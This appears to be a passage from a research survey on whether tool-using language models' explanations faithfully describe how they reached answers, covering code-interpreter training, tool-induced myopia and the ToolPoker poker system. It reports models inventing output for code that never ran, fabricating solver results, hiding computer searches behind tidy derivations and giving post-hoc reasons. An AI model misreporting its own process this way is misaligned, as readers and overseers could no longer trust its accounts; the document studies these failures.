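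None of this shows how the leading models behave. Somov and colleagues turned off the built-in reasoning mode of the Qwen-3 models, and they needed models that let a researcher write part of the reply. Han and colleagues explain that closed models often verify the integrity of their reasoning, which prevents direct edits. When Han and colleagues put the edited reasoning into the conversation instead, the models often treated it as the user's writing.

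#### Preference training

Somov and colleagues also trained Qwen-3 8B and Llama-3.1 8B with direct preference optimization, which uses pairs of outputs to make the preferred one more likely relative to the rejected one. Qwen's strong score on RiceChem rose from 0.52 to 0.73, and its scores on TabFact and CRUXEval each rose by 7 points. Llama's score on RiceChem rose only from 0.27 to 0.29.

On AVeriTeC, the trained Qwen model gave the correct verdict 92% of the time, and its verdict matched its own checklist 93% of the time. Its strong score was 0.29, no better than before. A fact-checker reading its output would see a sensible checklist and a verdict that agreed with it. They would have to change an answer in the checklist to discover that the verdict usually stayed the same.

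## Reasoning models trained to use a code interpreter

Somov and colleagues had to tell their models to call a tool, and their prompt made the models stop right after the call. Newer reasoning models learn during training when to run code, and they continue writing after the result comes back. This has made them much better at mathematics. But the training usually checks only the final answer, not whether the text around the code describes what happened.

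### The loop and the reward

Feng, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *ReTool*, describe an early version of this training from ByteDance. The model writes text until it reaches something worth computing, and then writes a Python program between two markers. The closing marker pauses the model while the surrounding software runs the program in a sandbox, an isolated environment for executing code. The output or error message goes into the model's context, and the model continues from there. A complete attempt at a problem has the form

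t₁, c₁, f₁, t₂, c₂, f₂, …, o

where t is text, c is code, f is what the sandbox returned and o is the final answer. In PAL the interpreter's output is the answer. Here the model writes o itself after reading the outputs, so it can use them, misread them or ignore them.

To give the model examples to imitate, Feng and colleagues took reasoning traces written without tools, had the hand calculations replaced with code and its output, and discarded any trace with a wrong final answer. The model therefore first learned tool use from traces in which code had been added to reasoning that had worked without it.

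The model was then trained with reinforcement learning, in which it attempts many problems and training makes the choices in successful attempts more likely. The reward is 1 if the final answer matches the reference answer and −1 if it doesn't. Feng and colleagues did not reward the model just for writing code that runs, partly to avoid reward hacking, in which a model earns reward without doing the task.

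Feng and colleagues also excluded the sandbox's output from the training loss, the quantity that training tries to reduce, mainly to keep training stable. Training therefore adjusts only how likely the model is to produce the tokens it wrote itself. If the program prints 280, the model reads 280 and continues, but it is not trained to produce the printed 280.

The method raised a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model's score on AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, from 26.7% to 67.0%, a strong result for its time. The same kind of training without code reached 40.0%. By the end of its training with code, the model included code in nearly 98% of its responses. The poker system in the next section learned to call its solver in the same way.

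Suppose the answer to a problem is 7. A model might run a search that prints 7 and report that the search gave 7. It might instead run the same search and then write a derivation ending in 7, as if it had never searched. Both attempts get a reward of 1. The simplest training algorithms give every token in an attempt equal credit, so they reinforce the derivation as strongly as the search that found the answer. The reward therefore does nothing to discourage false accounts, though this doesn't mean that models learn to give them.

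### A recipe from 2026

In *Teaching Thinking Models to Reason with Tools*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from two Qwen3 models that already reasoned well in text. When given Python, the models rarely used it. On BeyondAIME, a set of hard competition problems, the 4-billion-parameter model averaged 0.07 Python calls per attempt and the 30-billion-parameter model 0.00. With Python available, accuracy fell from 54.3% to 50.3% for the smaller model and from 66.0% to 58.0% for the larger one.

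One problem is to count the necklaces of 16 red and blue beads that have no three neighbouring beads of the same colour, treating rotated and flipped copies as the same. The standard method is to count the valid colourings that each of the 32 rotations and reflections leaves unchanged, then average the counts. The untrained 30B model did this in text and got 2420/32 = 75.625, which can't be a number of necklaces. It then called Python once, but the program contained the same wrong assumptions and rounded the fraction down, so the model answered 75. Running the program could not correct a mistake the model had copied into it, as with the inherited values that Amonkar's group found.

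After training, the model used Python to do the counting. The rotations gave a total of 2,272 and the reflections 544. Dividing their sum, 2,816, by 32 gives 88, the correct answer. The model then listed all 2,206 valid colourings, grouped the equivalent ones and got 88 again. Anyone with the log can trace each of these numbers to a particular run.

Cheng and colleagues changed the models' behaviour by fine-tuning them on traces from GPT-OSS-120B, which makes many short interpreter calls. The small model then averaged 29.3 calls per problem on BeyondAIME, compared with 1.2 when the teacher was a model that tended to write long, self-contained programs. Early in fine-tuning, a model could learn to make many short calls before it learned to use the results. One model repeated the same failing sequence for more than 80 calls in a row.

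The models then went through reinforcement learning on 4,325 difficult problems, again with a reward only for the final answer. With Python, the finished models scored 96.7% and 99.2% on AIME 2025, where ReTool's best score had been 54.3%. Cheng and colleagues had another model label what the code was for, and found that the code explored small cases or searched for solutions more often than it did precise arithmetic. Describing Python as a calculator would therefore misrepresent many of these solutions.

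Cheng and colleagues also removed questions that ask for a proof, because the reward needs a final answer that software can check. So the model could earn the full reward in training without having to prove anything.

#### Output from a program that never ran

Fine-tuning on tool traces alone led the model to keep writing programs and make up their output when Cheng and colleagues took the sandbox away.

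In one trace, the model had to determine whether 31 is a sum of exactly four powers of 2, each with a plus or minus sign. It wrote a short program to check this, wrote "False" as the result, and concluded that 31 can't be written this way. But 16 + 8 + 8 − 1 = 31, so the program would have returned "True". The model went on to larger cases the same way, and eventually repeated almost the same line more than 1,500 times until it ran out of tokens.

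This explanation is unfaithful because it credits a conclusion to a run that never happened. It looks just like a real run, with code, output and a conclusion drawn from the output, but anyone with access to the sandbox's log could check whether the code ran.

The small model's accuracy without tools fell from 54.3% to 34.1%. Mixing text-only traces into the fine-tuning data raised it to 49.0%, and the finished model scored 58.5%.

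### Answers that text alone almost never reaches

In *Understanding Tool-Integrated Reasoning*, Lin and Xu (2025) try to explain why tools help so much. They start from an earlier theoretical result that, when models reason only in text, reinforcement learning strengthens only solutions the model already produces some of the time. If the original model gives a solution zero probability, that solution never comes up in training, so training can't reinforce it.

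To show that a tool can get past this limit, Lin and Xu use a random oracle, an imaginary black box. For each new input, the box returns a string of m random bits, and it always returns the same string for the same input. Suppose that solving a problem requires the box's output for some input x. A model that can call the box simply reads the string. A model that can't must guess, and it guesses right with probability 2⁻ᵐ. If p is the probability of a given correct solution with the tool, then without the tool it is

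p × 2⁻ᵐ

With 20 bits, that is about a million times smaller. Lin and Xu count a solution as reachable if its probability is at least some threshold ε. For any ε between the two probabilities, the solution is reachable only with the tool.

The argument is sound, but it relies on a box whose output a model could not predict however long it reasoned. Given enough time, a model could work through any Python program by hand, so Lin and Xu's other argument, about length, matters more for mathematics. A loop that checks ten million numbers takes a few dozen tokens of code. In text, the model would have to write something about each number, and it would run out of room.

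Lin and Xu's proof also leaves a small gap. It shows that a model with a tool can still produce every text-only solution with nonzero probability. But if the model spends many of its attempts on code, that probability might drop below ε for some solutions, so tools could put them out of reach.

Their experiment suggests that this happens occasionally. They gave a Qwen3-8B model trained with Python, and the original model without Python, 256 attempts at each of 512 hard problems. Of these problems, 15.4% were solved only by the trained model and 1.8% only by the original. The trained model had also had extra reinforcement learning, so Python may not account for all of the improvement.

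Newer models can depend on the tool even more heavily. On the combinatorial problems in *MathConstraint* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 18.5% without Python and 70.5% with it, and about 60% of its calls ran brute-force loops. When a model can rarely solve a problem without searching, a derivation that leaves out the search probably doesn't fully describe how the model found the answer. The derivation may still be correct, since an argument is often much easier to find once you know the answer.

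A model can also be open about its search and still get the wrong answer. One of Lin and Xu's examples asks for the number of pairs (m, n), with both numbers at most 100, for which a polygon with m sides of length a and n sides of a different length b can be inscribed in a circle of radius a + b. The model derived an equation, had Python test all 10,000 pairs, and gave the printed result, 940, which was wrong.

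The model says openly where 940 came from. But Python only counted the solutions of an equation that the model had chosen, and that equation assumes that the centre of the circle lies inside the polygon. A triangle with sides of 1, 1 and about 1.97 fits in a circle of radius about 2.97, so the pair (2, 1) should count, but the program leaves it out.

### Tool-induced myopia

Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, studied how access to a code interpreter affects a model's mathematical arguments. They found a problem they call tool-induced myopia, in which the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute. It might test many cases and treat the result as a general proof, or stop as soon as the code returns a plausible number. Using code for an exact calculation doesn't count as myopia if the model also supplies the necessary derivation.

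They collected 1,679 competition problems for which GPT-5 judged Python to be useful but not sufficient, and used 1,000 of them to test seven models from 2025 with and without a code interpreter. They used four measures:

- **Accuracy** is the share of final answers that are correct.
- **Win rate** comes from GPT-5, which compares a model's solutions with and without the tool and picks the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy or algebra.
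- **Miss rate** is the share of steps in a reference solution that the model's solution lacks.
- **Step accuracy** comes from a smaller model trained to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

The last three cover only problems that the model answered correctly. All figures are percentages:

| Model | Accuracy, no tool | Accuracy, tool | Comparisons won with tool | Miss rate, no tool | Miss rate, tool |
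|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0 | 28.7 | 41.4 | 45.7 | 49.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6 | 27.0 | 45.6 | 48.1 | 49.9 |
| o4-mini | 45.1 | 64.4 | 50.9 | 45.5 | 47.6 |
| GPT-5 | 67.5 | 71.9 | 44.0 | 38.8 | 43.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3 | 25.1 | 47.3 | 54.2 | 56.6 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4 | 45.7 | 45.4 | 40.2 | 40.9 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0 | 40.5 | 58.6 | 50.9 | 52.8 |
| Average | 37.8 | 43.3 | 47.6 | 46.2 | 48.8 |

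Average step accuracy also fell with the tool, from 76.7% to 71.1%. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues conclude that tools improve answers while making the reasoning worse.

More than four fifths of the total gain in accuracy comes from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4, which are also the only two models whose solutions GPT-5 preferred with the tool. But both did worse with the tool on the other two measures of reasoning, and Claude's step accuracy fell from 77.9% to 57.8%. GPT-5 is the only model with both a substantial gain in accuracy and a clearly lower win rate.

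Some of the lower win rates probably have little to do with running code. GPT-4.1-mini ran code on only 16.4% of the problems. If its versions with and without the tool were equally good when it ran no code, the tool version would have won almost 42% of the comparisons even if it lost every time it ran code, and it actually won 41.4%. It may have run code more often on the problems it answered correctly, but just having the tool available, or some difference in the set-up, seems to have changed how the model wrote.

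The miss rate can penalise valid solutions that differ from the reference, as Fatahi Bayat and colleagues acknowledge. Even without tools, the models left out nearly half of the reference steps while reaching the right answer, and some of them must have taken a different valid route.

When both versions of a model answered correctly, GPT-5 found logical errors more often in the tool-assisted solutions for all seven models, and unsupported assumptions more often for six. But Claude made far fewer strategy and algebra errors with the tool, which may explain why its tool-assisted solutions won. The gap between the two versions generally widened as tool calls increased, though models probably make more calls on harder problems, so the calls may not be the cause.

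Fatahi Bayat and colleagues also read ten correct solutions from each model themselves, choosing ones that had lost to the version without the tool, contained steps flagged as wrong and had the highest miss rates. They found myopia in 54.3% of these. This confirms that the problem exists, but the rate among ordinary solutions must be lower because they picked the most suspicious cases.

### Honest searches and tidy derivations

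These measures test whether a solution justifies its answer, not whether it describes how the model reached that answer. *Measuring AI Reasoning* (2026) likewise distinguishes the validity of a trace from its faithfulness.

One of the myopia examples, from Gemini 2.5 Flash, seems to be a faithful account. The problem asks for every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. The model found the set from 6 to 11 by algebra. It then had Python try all 15 ways of pairing the numbers for successive starting numbers. The script also found the sets from 1 to 6 and from 2 to 7. The model wrote that the search "strongly suggests these are the only solutions".

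That isn't a proof, because the search stopped at some bound. But the model reported what it had done and didn't overstate the result, and a reader who knows this can see exactly what is missing. Let n be the smallest number in the set. The two products come closest to falling short of the third when the third is (n + 4)(n + 5) and the other two are n(n + 3) and (n + 1)(n + 2). The difference is then

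n² − 3n − 18 = (n − 6)(n + 3)

which is positive for every n above 6. No set starting above 6 can work, so checking the first six sets is enough. The model had already written down this quadratic, and needed one more sentence to turn its search into a proof.

An example from o4-mini is harder to judge. The problem asks for the maximum number of cells a chess piece can visit on a 7 × 7 board without repeating one, if it moves like a king but must change columns on every move. The model gave the right answer, 43. It appealed to a "sharper" counting argument to rule out longer paths, but didn't give the argument. It suggested that a path of that length could be found by computer search or easily drawn by hand, but we can't tell from this whether it had done either.

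A short proof shows that 43 is the limit. Every move takes the piece to a neighbouring column, so its path alternates between odd and even columns. The even columns contain 21 cells, so the path can include at most 22 cells in the odd ones.

A model could run a search, get 43, and then write this proof without mentioning the search. The proof would be valid, and a judge looking for complete reasoning should prefer it to "I searched and found nothing longer than 43". But the proof would be misleading about where the answer came from, while the sentence about the search would be faithful. A good answer would give both, because a mathematician mostly needs the proof, and someone deciding whether to rely on the model for the next problem needs to know about the search.

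Fatahi Bayat and colleagues list phrases that often come just before myopia, such as "one numerically finds". They note that weaker models tend to use such phrases, while GPT-5 replaces a derivation with code output without disclosing it. The undisclosed replacement is worse for faithfulness, because the phrases at least let the reader see that the result comes from a computation.

#### Training models to rely less on the tool

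Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tried two remedies on GPT-4.1. First, they added a sentence, written as if by the model, about treating code results only as hints and deriving the solution mathematically. The tool version's win rate rose from 45.6% to 52.7%, but its accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%.

The other method was direct preference optimization, which Somov and colleagues also used. The preferred solutions came from GPT-4.1 with the added sentence. For the rejected ones, GPT-4.1 rewrote passages that followed a block of code so that they relied on the output and skipped some of the mathematics. After this training, the win rate rose to 58.2%, the miss rate fell from 49.9% to 46.6%, and accuracy rose slightly to 27.6%. Step accuracy fell slightly, from 85.9% to 83.3%.

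By these measures the training mostly worked, but it may have made the model's explanations less faithful. The preferred and rejected versions contain the same code, output and final answer, and differ only in their prose. The instructions for the rejected versions suggested phrases such as "the computation suggests". From such pairs, a model could learn to reason more carefully about what its code returns, or it could learn to run the same search and stop mentioning it. The study's measures can't distinguish these two outcomes, because both would produce fuller derivations. Researchers could help separate them by changing the code's output and checking whether the answer follows the new output or the written derivation.

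### Models that discard correct results

Models can also run the right program and then not use the result. *When to Trust Tools?* used a language model to audit more than 32,000 solutions. Among the wrong answers, 40% to 60% contained a conflict between the audited model's reasoning and the tool's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

One problem asks for the square of the shortest distance from the origin to the curve y = x²/2 − 9. The model reached 18 through its own reasoning, Python returned 17, and the model answered 18. Python was right, because the curve passes through (4, −1), whose squared distance from the origin is 16 + 1 = 17. A reader who saw working code in this solution might assume that the answer came from it. Comparing the final answer with the last code output would reveal the mismatch.

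The prompts may have contributed. The prompt for the SimpleTIR models said that code results were only auxiliary and that the models could choose whether to believe them. Models shouldn't always defer to the tool, since the program may be wrong. Accuracy fell when the researchers made the models accept every result.

Their remedy is to estimate how much the model's own code deserves to be trusted. At each position in the program, they take the highest probability the model gave to any token, and then combine these values into a geometric mean:

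C = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

A few uncertain tokens can lower this score. For example, a toy program of three tokens with probabilities of 0.99, 0.98 and 0.90 has a C of about 0.956, just below the threshold of 0.96 used in the main experiments.

If C reaches the threshold, the software inserts a sentence into the trace telling the model to accept the result. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to improve the code or reconsider its reasoning. Without further training, eight open models with up to 32 billion parameters gained 4.1 to 7.5 points in average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks. The models still ignored some correct results after being told to accept them.

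The inserted sentences are in the first person. A trace might read "I have great confidence in the code above", followed by the model's decision to accept the output. The sentence influences the answer and reflects a measurement of the model's probabilities, but a script wrote it. Someone reading the finished trace would mistake it for the model's own reasoning.

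## A poker solver picks the action and the model writes the reasons

A model that finds the answer 43 by searching can still prove that 43 is right, but in poker there may be no single right action to prove. The best strategies choose some actions at random, so a player with a given hand sometimes bets and sometimes doesn't, even though neither choice is better. If a solver picks betting this way and a model then argues that betting was best, the argument is false, even if it sounds professional.

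In *How Far Are LLMs from Professional Poker Players?*, Dai, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe ToolPoker, a system in which this could easily happen. They used a method adapted from ReTool to train a small language model to call a poker solver and explain its actions as a professional player would.

### Models playing without a solver

Dai and colleagues first had eight models play two forms of poker without tools. Leduc Hold'em has a six-card deck, one private card for each player and one shared card. Limit Texas Hold'em has a full deck, two private cards for each player, up to five shared cards, and bets of fixed size. All eight models lost chips to the equilibrium solvers in both games. The group blamed this on three flaws: the models relied on rules of thumb, got facts about the hand wrong, and showed a "knowing–doing gap", in which a model's reasoning supports one action but it takes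 another.

GPT-4o showed the gap with a king and a ten of different suits. It had put 1 chip in the pot and its opponent had put in 2, so staying in would cost 1 more. A hand's equity is the share of the pot it would win on average if the remaining cards came out with no more betting, and this hand's equity was about 60%. Pot odds give the equity a player needs in order to call. If the pot holds P chips and calling costs c, that is

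c / (P + c)

which here is 1/(3 + 1), or 25%. Later bets complicate this, but folding was clearly wrong. GPT-4o wrote that the hand was too weak to continue profitably, concluded that the best decision was to call, and folded.

Oddly, the paper lists only the other two flaws for this hand. In the hand it uses as an example of the gap, Qwen2.5-3B's text and action agree. The paper says the model argued for folding and then raised, but the trace printed in the appendix favors raising. Qwen's mistake was factual. It called a two of clubs and a ten of hearts a "suited connector", though the cards have different suits and are far apart in rank.

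The group had GPT-4.1-mini judge 20 traces from each of five models, giving each trace a score from 0 to 2 for how well the text matched the action. The models' averages ranged from 1.53 to 1.88. We can't tell from these averages how often the text failed to match the action, because an average of 1.53 could mean that almost a quarter of the traces contradicted the action or that almost half were ambiguous.

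Even without a solver, newer models play much better than older ones. In *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026), models played no-limit hold'em against a superhuman poker program. GPT-4 lost 136 big blinds per 100 hands (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets), while GPT-5.3 lost 16. *PokerSkill* (Li, Wang and Huang, 2026) cut GPT-5.5's losses from 13.2 to 5.7 by giving it rules written by expert players.

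Li and colleagues also describe a problem related to the knowing–doing gap. A model can explain pot odds and bluffing when asked, but may apply the wrong concept during a hand. Its text and action can then agree even though both are wrong.

### How an equilibrium solver chooses: Kuhn poker

At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing strategy while the other player's strategy stays the same. Kuhn poker, which the mathematician Harold Kuhn published in 1950, is small enough to illustrate this.

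The deck is a Jack, a Queen and a King. Two players put in 1 chip each and receive one card each. The first player can bet 1 more chip or check, which means passing without betting. If the first player checks, the second player has the same choice. A player facing a bet calls or folds. If nobody folds, the higher card wins.

ToolPoker's solver uses counterfactual regret minimization (CFR), which finds an equilibrium by playing the game against itself over many rounds. For each action at each decision, it keeps a running total called regret:

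rₜ(a) = rₜ₋₁(a) + uₜ(a) − uₜ

Here uₜ(a) is the average payoff action a would earn in round t, and uₜ is the average payoff of the current mix of actions. In the basic version, the next round's strategy plays actions with positive regret in proportion to that regret and doesn't play actions with negative regret. The method is called "counterfactual" because it evaluates each decision as if the player had tried to reach it.

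Suppose both players start by choosing every action with probability one half, and the first player holds the Jack. A bet loses 2 chips if the opponent calls and wins 1 if the opponent folds, so it earns −0.5 on average. Checking earns −1.25 on average, because the player will sometimes call a bet with a card that can't win. Choosing between the two at random earns −0.875. Betting therefore gets a regret of +0.375 and checking −0.375, so in the next round the first player always bets with the Jack.

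That makes calling more profitable for the opponent, whose regrets change in turn, and the strategies shift back and forth. Their average over all the rounds approaches an equilibrium. No step of the algorithm involves an argument about why a Jack should bet.

Kuhn poker has many equilibria. In all of them, the first player bets a Jack with some probability between zero and one third, and bets a King three times as often. The second player always calls with a King. With a Queen, the second player calls a bet one third of the time and checks after a check. The first player's results with a Jack are then:

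| Opponent's card | If the Jack bets | If the Jack checks |
|---|---|---|
| King | The opponent calls: −2 | The opponent bets and the Jack folds: −1 |
| Queen | 1/3 × (−2) + 2/3 × (+1) = 0 | Both players check: −1 |
| Average | −1 | −1 |

Betting a Jack and checking it both lose 1 chip on average, but the bet affects how much the player wins with other cards. When an opponent with a Queen faces a bet, the bettor has a Jack one time in four. Calling wins 2 chips against a Jack and loses 2 otherwise, for an average of −1, the same as folding. If the first player never bet a Jack, an opponent with a Queen could always fold, and betting a King would win nothing extra. If the first player bet every Jack, an opponent with a Queen should always call.

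When an equilibrium player bets a Jack, the strategy sets the probability of betting and a random draw decides the action. The explanation "betting was better" would be false, because betting and checking a Jack lose the same amount. A true explanation would be that the strategy sometimes bets a Jack so that a Queen can't safely fold, and that the random draw selected a bet this time.

The same applies in the full game. *Solver-Guided Reasoning for Mixed-Equilibrium Strategies* (Wang, Beardsell and colleagues, 2026) explains that when an equilibrium strategy uses two actions with the same hand in the same situation, they must have equal value, apart from the solver's approximation error. If one were better, the player could gain by choosing it more often.

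### How ToolPoker learned to explain the solver

As in ReTool, the model writes the final answer after reading the tool's output, so ToolPoker can choose a different action from the solver's. Dai and colleagues combined several programs behind a single interface because coordinating separate calls led to errors that spread through the reasoning. One call returns an action, the probability the solver gives each possible action, the hand's equity, and both players' ranges, which are the hands each player might hold and the probability of each hand.

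The interface returns the action and the equity together, but CFR selects the action and a separate calculator works out the equity. A sentence such as "with 60% equity, we should raise" presents the equity as the reason for the raise, a connection that neither program computed.

#### Reasons written for a known action

The model first learned to write explanations from about 5,000 examples in which GPT-5-mini wrote the reasons. GPT-5-mini's prompt contained the game state, both players' ranges and chances of winning, the solver's mix of actions, and the action to explain. GPT-5-mini had to cover eight numbered points, ending with why the player should take that action. Software then removed examples whose action didn't match the solver's or whose reasoning got low scores from the judge. After that, a script added the solver call and its output to the text.

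These reasons are necessarily post-hoc, because GPT-5-mini had the action before it wrote them. They could still be true, but the prompt also instructed GPT-5-mini to cite specific regret values without supplying any.

The same project had earlier trained Qwen2.5-7B on such explanations without giving it a solver. In one Leduc hand, the legal actions were fold, check and raise, but the model wrote that the CFR equilibrium was to call with probability 1.0 and that the regret tables favoured only calling, and then it called. No solver had run. The prompt had asked the model to explain CFR's action without telling it what that action was, so the model made one up, much as Cheng and colleagues' model made up Python output.

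The paper's sample of ToolPoker's training data has problems too. In the text, each player has contributed 10 chips to the pot, but the solver call gives 6, so the solver would have analysed the wrong pot. The solver call also lists raise, fold and check as the legal actions, but the example ends with "call", which may just be a careless word for "check".

#### A reward for the action

The group then used reinforcement learning on 400,000 positions, with the reward

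R = R_answer + α_f R_format + α_t R_tool

R_answer is 1 if the model's action matches the solver's and −1 if it doesn't. R_format is 1 if the reasoning, solver call, output and answer come in the required order, and 0 otherwise. R_tool is the fraction of tool calls that succeed. The two α values are weights. The reward doesn't depend on whether the reasons are true.

The reward is also poorly suited to random mixing. Suppose the equilibrium strategy bets a Jack one third of the time, and the reference action is a random draw from that mix. A model that makes its own draw in the same proportions will match the reference 5 times in 9. A model that always checks will match it 6 times in 9 and get more reward, even though an opponent holding a Queen can then safely fold to any bet. The paper doesn't specify whether the tool returns the same draw that the reward uses. If it does, the model can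 copy that draw and the problem disappears.

### Chips and judged explanations

Each match lasted 100 games, made up of 50 deals played twice with the players' positions swapped. Three of the opponents, NFSP, DQN and DMC, are programs that learned by reinforcement learning. The fourth was an equilibrium solver: CFR+, a faster version of CFR, in Leduc, and DeepCFR, which estimates regrets with a neural network, in Limit Hold'em. In the table below, "Trained without a solver to call" is the earlier model, which learned from explanations and solver-based rewards:

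| Game and opponent | Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | Trained without a solver to call | ToolPoker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc, NFSP | −57.5 | −37.0 | +11.5 |
| Leduc, DQN | −93.0 | −64.5 | +18.0 |
| Leduc, DMC | −73.0 | −43.5 | +1.0 |
| Leduc, CFR+ | −68.5 | −34.0 | −3.0 |
| Limit, NFSP | −53.5 | −77.5 | +60.5 |
| Limit, DQN | −188.0 | −82.5 | +63.0 |
| Limit, DMC | −144.0 | −80.5 | +61.5 |
| Limit, DeepCFR | −101.0 | −70.2 | −5.0 |

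The solver clearly improved ToolPoker's play. Dai and colleagues attribute its small losses against the equilibrium solvers to occasional mistakes, in which ToolPoker described the hand wrongly to its solver or didn't follow the solver's action. It may have made those mistakes, but these results can't show that they caused the losses. One game of Leduc can be worth up to 14 chips and one game of Limit Hold'em up to 99, so a perfect copy of the solver could also finish 3 or 5 chips behind after 100 games by chance.

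The judge scored explanations from 0 to 2 on three things: whether they used game theory instead of rules of thumb, whether their facts were accurate, and whether they matched the action. These are the scores for Leduc, with the chips won or lost against CFR+:

| Model | Game theory | Facts | Match with action | Chips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.95 | 0.86 | 1.68 | −68.5 |
| Explanations, then self-play | 1.89 | 0.88 | 1.66 | −103.5 |
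| Explanations, then solver-based rewards | 1.93 | 1.06 | 1.86 | −34.0 |
| o4-mini, no tools | 1.80 | 1.56 | 1.85 | −8.0 |
| ReTool's method with poker tools | 1.84 | 1.65 | 1.88 | −8.0 |
| ToolPoker without the answer reward | 1.89 | 1.08 | 1.45 | −54.5 |
| ToolPoker | 1.96 | 1.95 | 1.91 | −3.0 |

The solver improved factual accuracy the most, which makes sense because it supplies the numbers. ToolPoker scored only 0.06 higher than o4-mini on matching the action. With 20 traces per model, one extra point on a single trace would account for most of that difference.

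The game-theory score seems to measure style. The model trained on explanations and then by playing against itself lost 103.5 chips to CFR+, more than the untrained model did, yet scored 1.89. ToolPoker without its answer reward also lost heavily and scored 1.89. When ToolPoker could reach its solver only some of the time, its game-theory and matching scores stayed fairly high, and factual accuracy fell first. Dai and colleagues take this as a sign that the model had internalized strategic reasoning, but it could equally have learned to write like a professional.

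The other ablations are consistent with this. Removing the format reward barely changed play or scores, and removing the tool-use reward lowered both slightly. Removing the example explanations lowered the game-theory score and weakened play. With the examples but no reinforcement learning, the model wrote in the right style but played badly and made more factual errors.

There is little evidence that the judge is reliable. GPT-5 also judged ToolPoker's Limit Hold'em explanations, and its average scores were within 0.04 of GPT-4.1-mini's. To show that the judge agrees with people, the paper relies mainly on 20 professional-style explanations, all of which got full marks. But GPT-5 helped to produce those explanations, and full marks for good examples don't show that the judge would give a bad one a low score. The group tuned the judge's instructions on a small set of good, medium and poor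 explanations, but the paper gives no error rate.

### Two good explanations of opposite actions

Suppose the solver returns "bet" for a Jack in Kuhn poker. The model could write, "A Jack can't win a showdown, so we can win only if the opponent folds. A Queen will fold two times in three, so betting is best." If the solver returns "check" for the same card, the model could write, "A Jack can't win a showdown, and a King will always call. Checking risks one chip less, so checking is best."

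Every statement in both explanations is true except the last. Each uses probabilities and supports its action. Under the judge's instructions, both could get 2 out of 2 on all three scores. The judge of factual accuracy receives the chances of winning and the ranges, but not the value of each action, which it would need to determine that betting and checking are equally good. It is also instructed not to penalise a preference for one action over another.

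The judge gives full marks for matching the action only if the reasoning "unambiguously supports the final action", and 1 if the reasoning suggests several options. The true explanation, that betting and checking are equally good and a random draw came up "bet", would therefore score worse, probably 1.

This affects more than the final scores. The group used the same measures to filter the training examples, so the filter may have removed some of the most honest explanations. Many of the remaining ones presumably mention the solver's mix, because the writing prompt asked for a paragraph on it. But that paragraph is about which action is more likely, and an explanation can correctly report a mix of one third and two thirds and still conclude that the chosen action was best.

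### When equity and ranges do explain an action

A defender of ToolPoker could reply that a poker student wants to know why an action is good, not read a list of millions of regret updates. Equity and ranges may be the right explanation even if the solver didn't use them to choose the action.

That is a fair reply, but it changes what the explanation is about. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) uses the philosopher Donald Davidson's distinction between a reason that merely rationalizes an action and the reason for which someone acted. Equity could be a true reason to raise without being the reason ToolPoker raised. The explanation would then be faithful to the game but not to the system, and should be worded as "raising is good here because" rather than "I raised because".

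Even as an account of the game, the model's explanation can be right only if the chosen action is worth more than the alternatives. GPT-4o's king and ten easily meet this condition, since calling is worth more than folding. The Jack doesn't, because there is no advantage to explain. ToolPoker could often distinguish the two cases, because its interface returns the solver's mix of actions, and when a mix contains two actions, they are about equally good.

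The explanation must also cite facts that would change the solver's action if they were different. In a no-limit hold'em example from Wang and colleagues, the shared cards are an eight, a six and a five, and the opponent has just raised. One player holds a ten and a nine, another a Jack and a four. A seven would complete a straight for either hand, but the solver never folds the ten and nine, while it folds the Jack and four. "We need a seven for a straight" is true of both hands, so it can't explain why the solver folds only one of them. Part of the difference is that the ten and nine would make the best possible straight.

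When the solver mixes actions, the explanation must cover the whole range as well. The solver may bet one hand because the betting range needs some bluffs, and check a stronger one. Provost and colleagues found that models' reasoning tends to cover only which action is most profitable for the current hand, and seldom the other hands the player could have held.

Wang and colleagues also tested whether explanations capture what the solver does. They compressed its strategy into a small decision tree and used the tree to write rules that contrast similar hands, like the two above. A language model then predicted the solver's probabilities for a hand whose solution it couldn't see. Its average error per action was 0.211 with no help and 0.100 with a rule. The error rose to 0.256 when the model instead received a summary of equities and expected values, the kind of numbers ToolPoker quotes, with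 no indication of which ones mattered.

*Explaining Chess and Go with Discovered Motifs* (2026) applies a similar approach to chess engines by checking whether the ideas in an explanation carry over to continuations the explainer hasn't seen. Explanations from eight language models often relied on surface-level observations. Neither study tested ToolPoker, so these results may not apply to its explanations.

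An explanation that passed such a test would accurately describe the pattern in the solver's play. It still wouldn't describe the regret updates that produced the pattern or, when the strategy mixes several actions, the random draw that selected one.

### The swapped-action test

An intervention test could show whether ToolPoker's explanations depend on the numbers or just follow the action. The model would call the solver as usual, but the experimenter would change the action in the output before the model reads it, keeping the equity, the ranges and the mix the same. The experimenter would then check what the model does and how it explains it.

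The result means different things depending on whether the solver ever takes the new action with that hand:

| Change to the output | What a faithful explanation would do | What would show rationalization |
|---|---|---|
| "Bet" becomes "check", and the mix contains both | State both times that the two are equally good | Argue for betting before the change and for checking after it |
| "Bet" becomes "check", and the solver never checks | Point out that the action conflicts with the mix | Argue that checking is best |

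The first row is the cleaner test because the real solver could have produced either output, so a false explanation can't be blamed on a broken tool. If the model writes that betting is best in one run and that checking is best in the other, with every other number unchanged, at least one of the two explanations is false, and for a Jack in Kuhn poker both are.

In the second row, an objection in the model's explanation would be justified. Repeating the test without the mix would show whether the model can detect the problem from equity and ranges alone.

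Either version needs a comparison with unedited runs, because a model may write something different each time. It also helps to include an edit that shouldn't matter. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) reports that even a neutral sentence naming no action, when added to an agent's unfinished reasoning, changed the agent's preferred action in 9.6% of cases.

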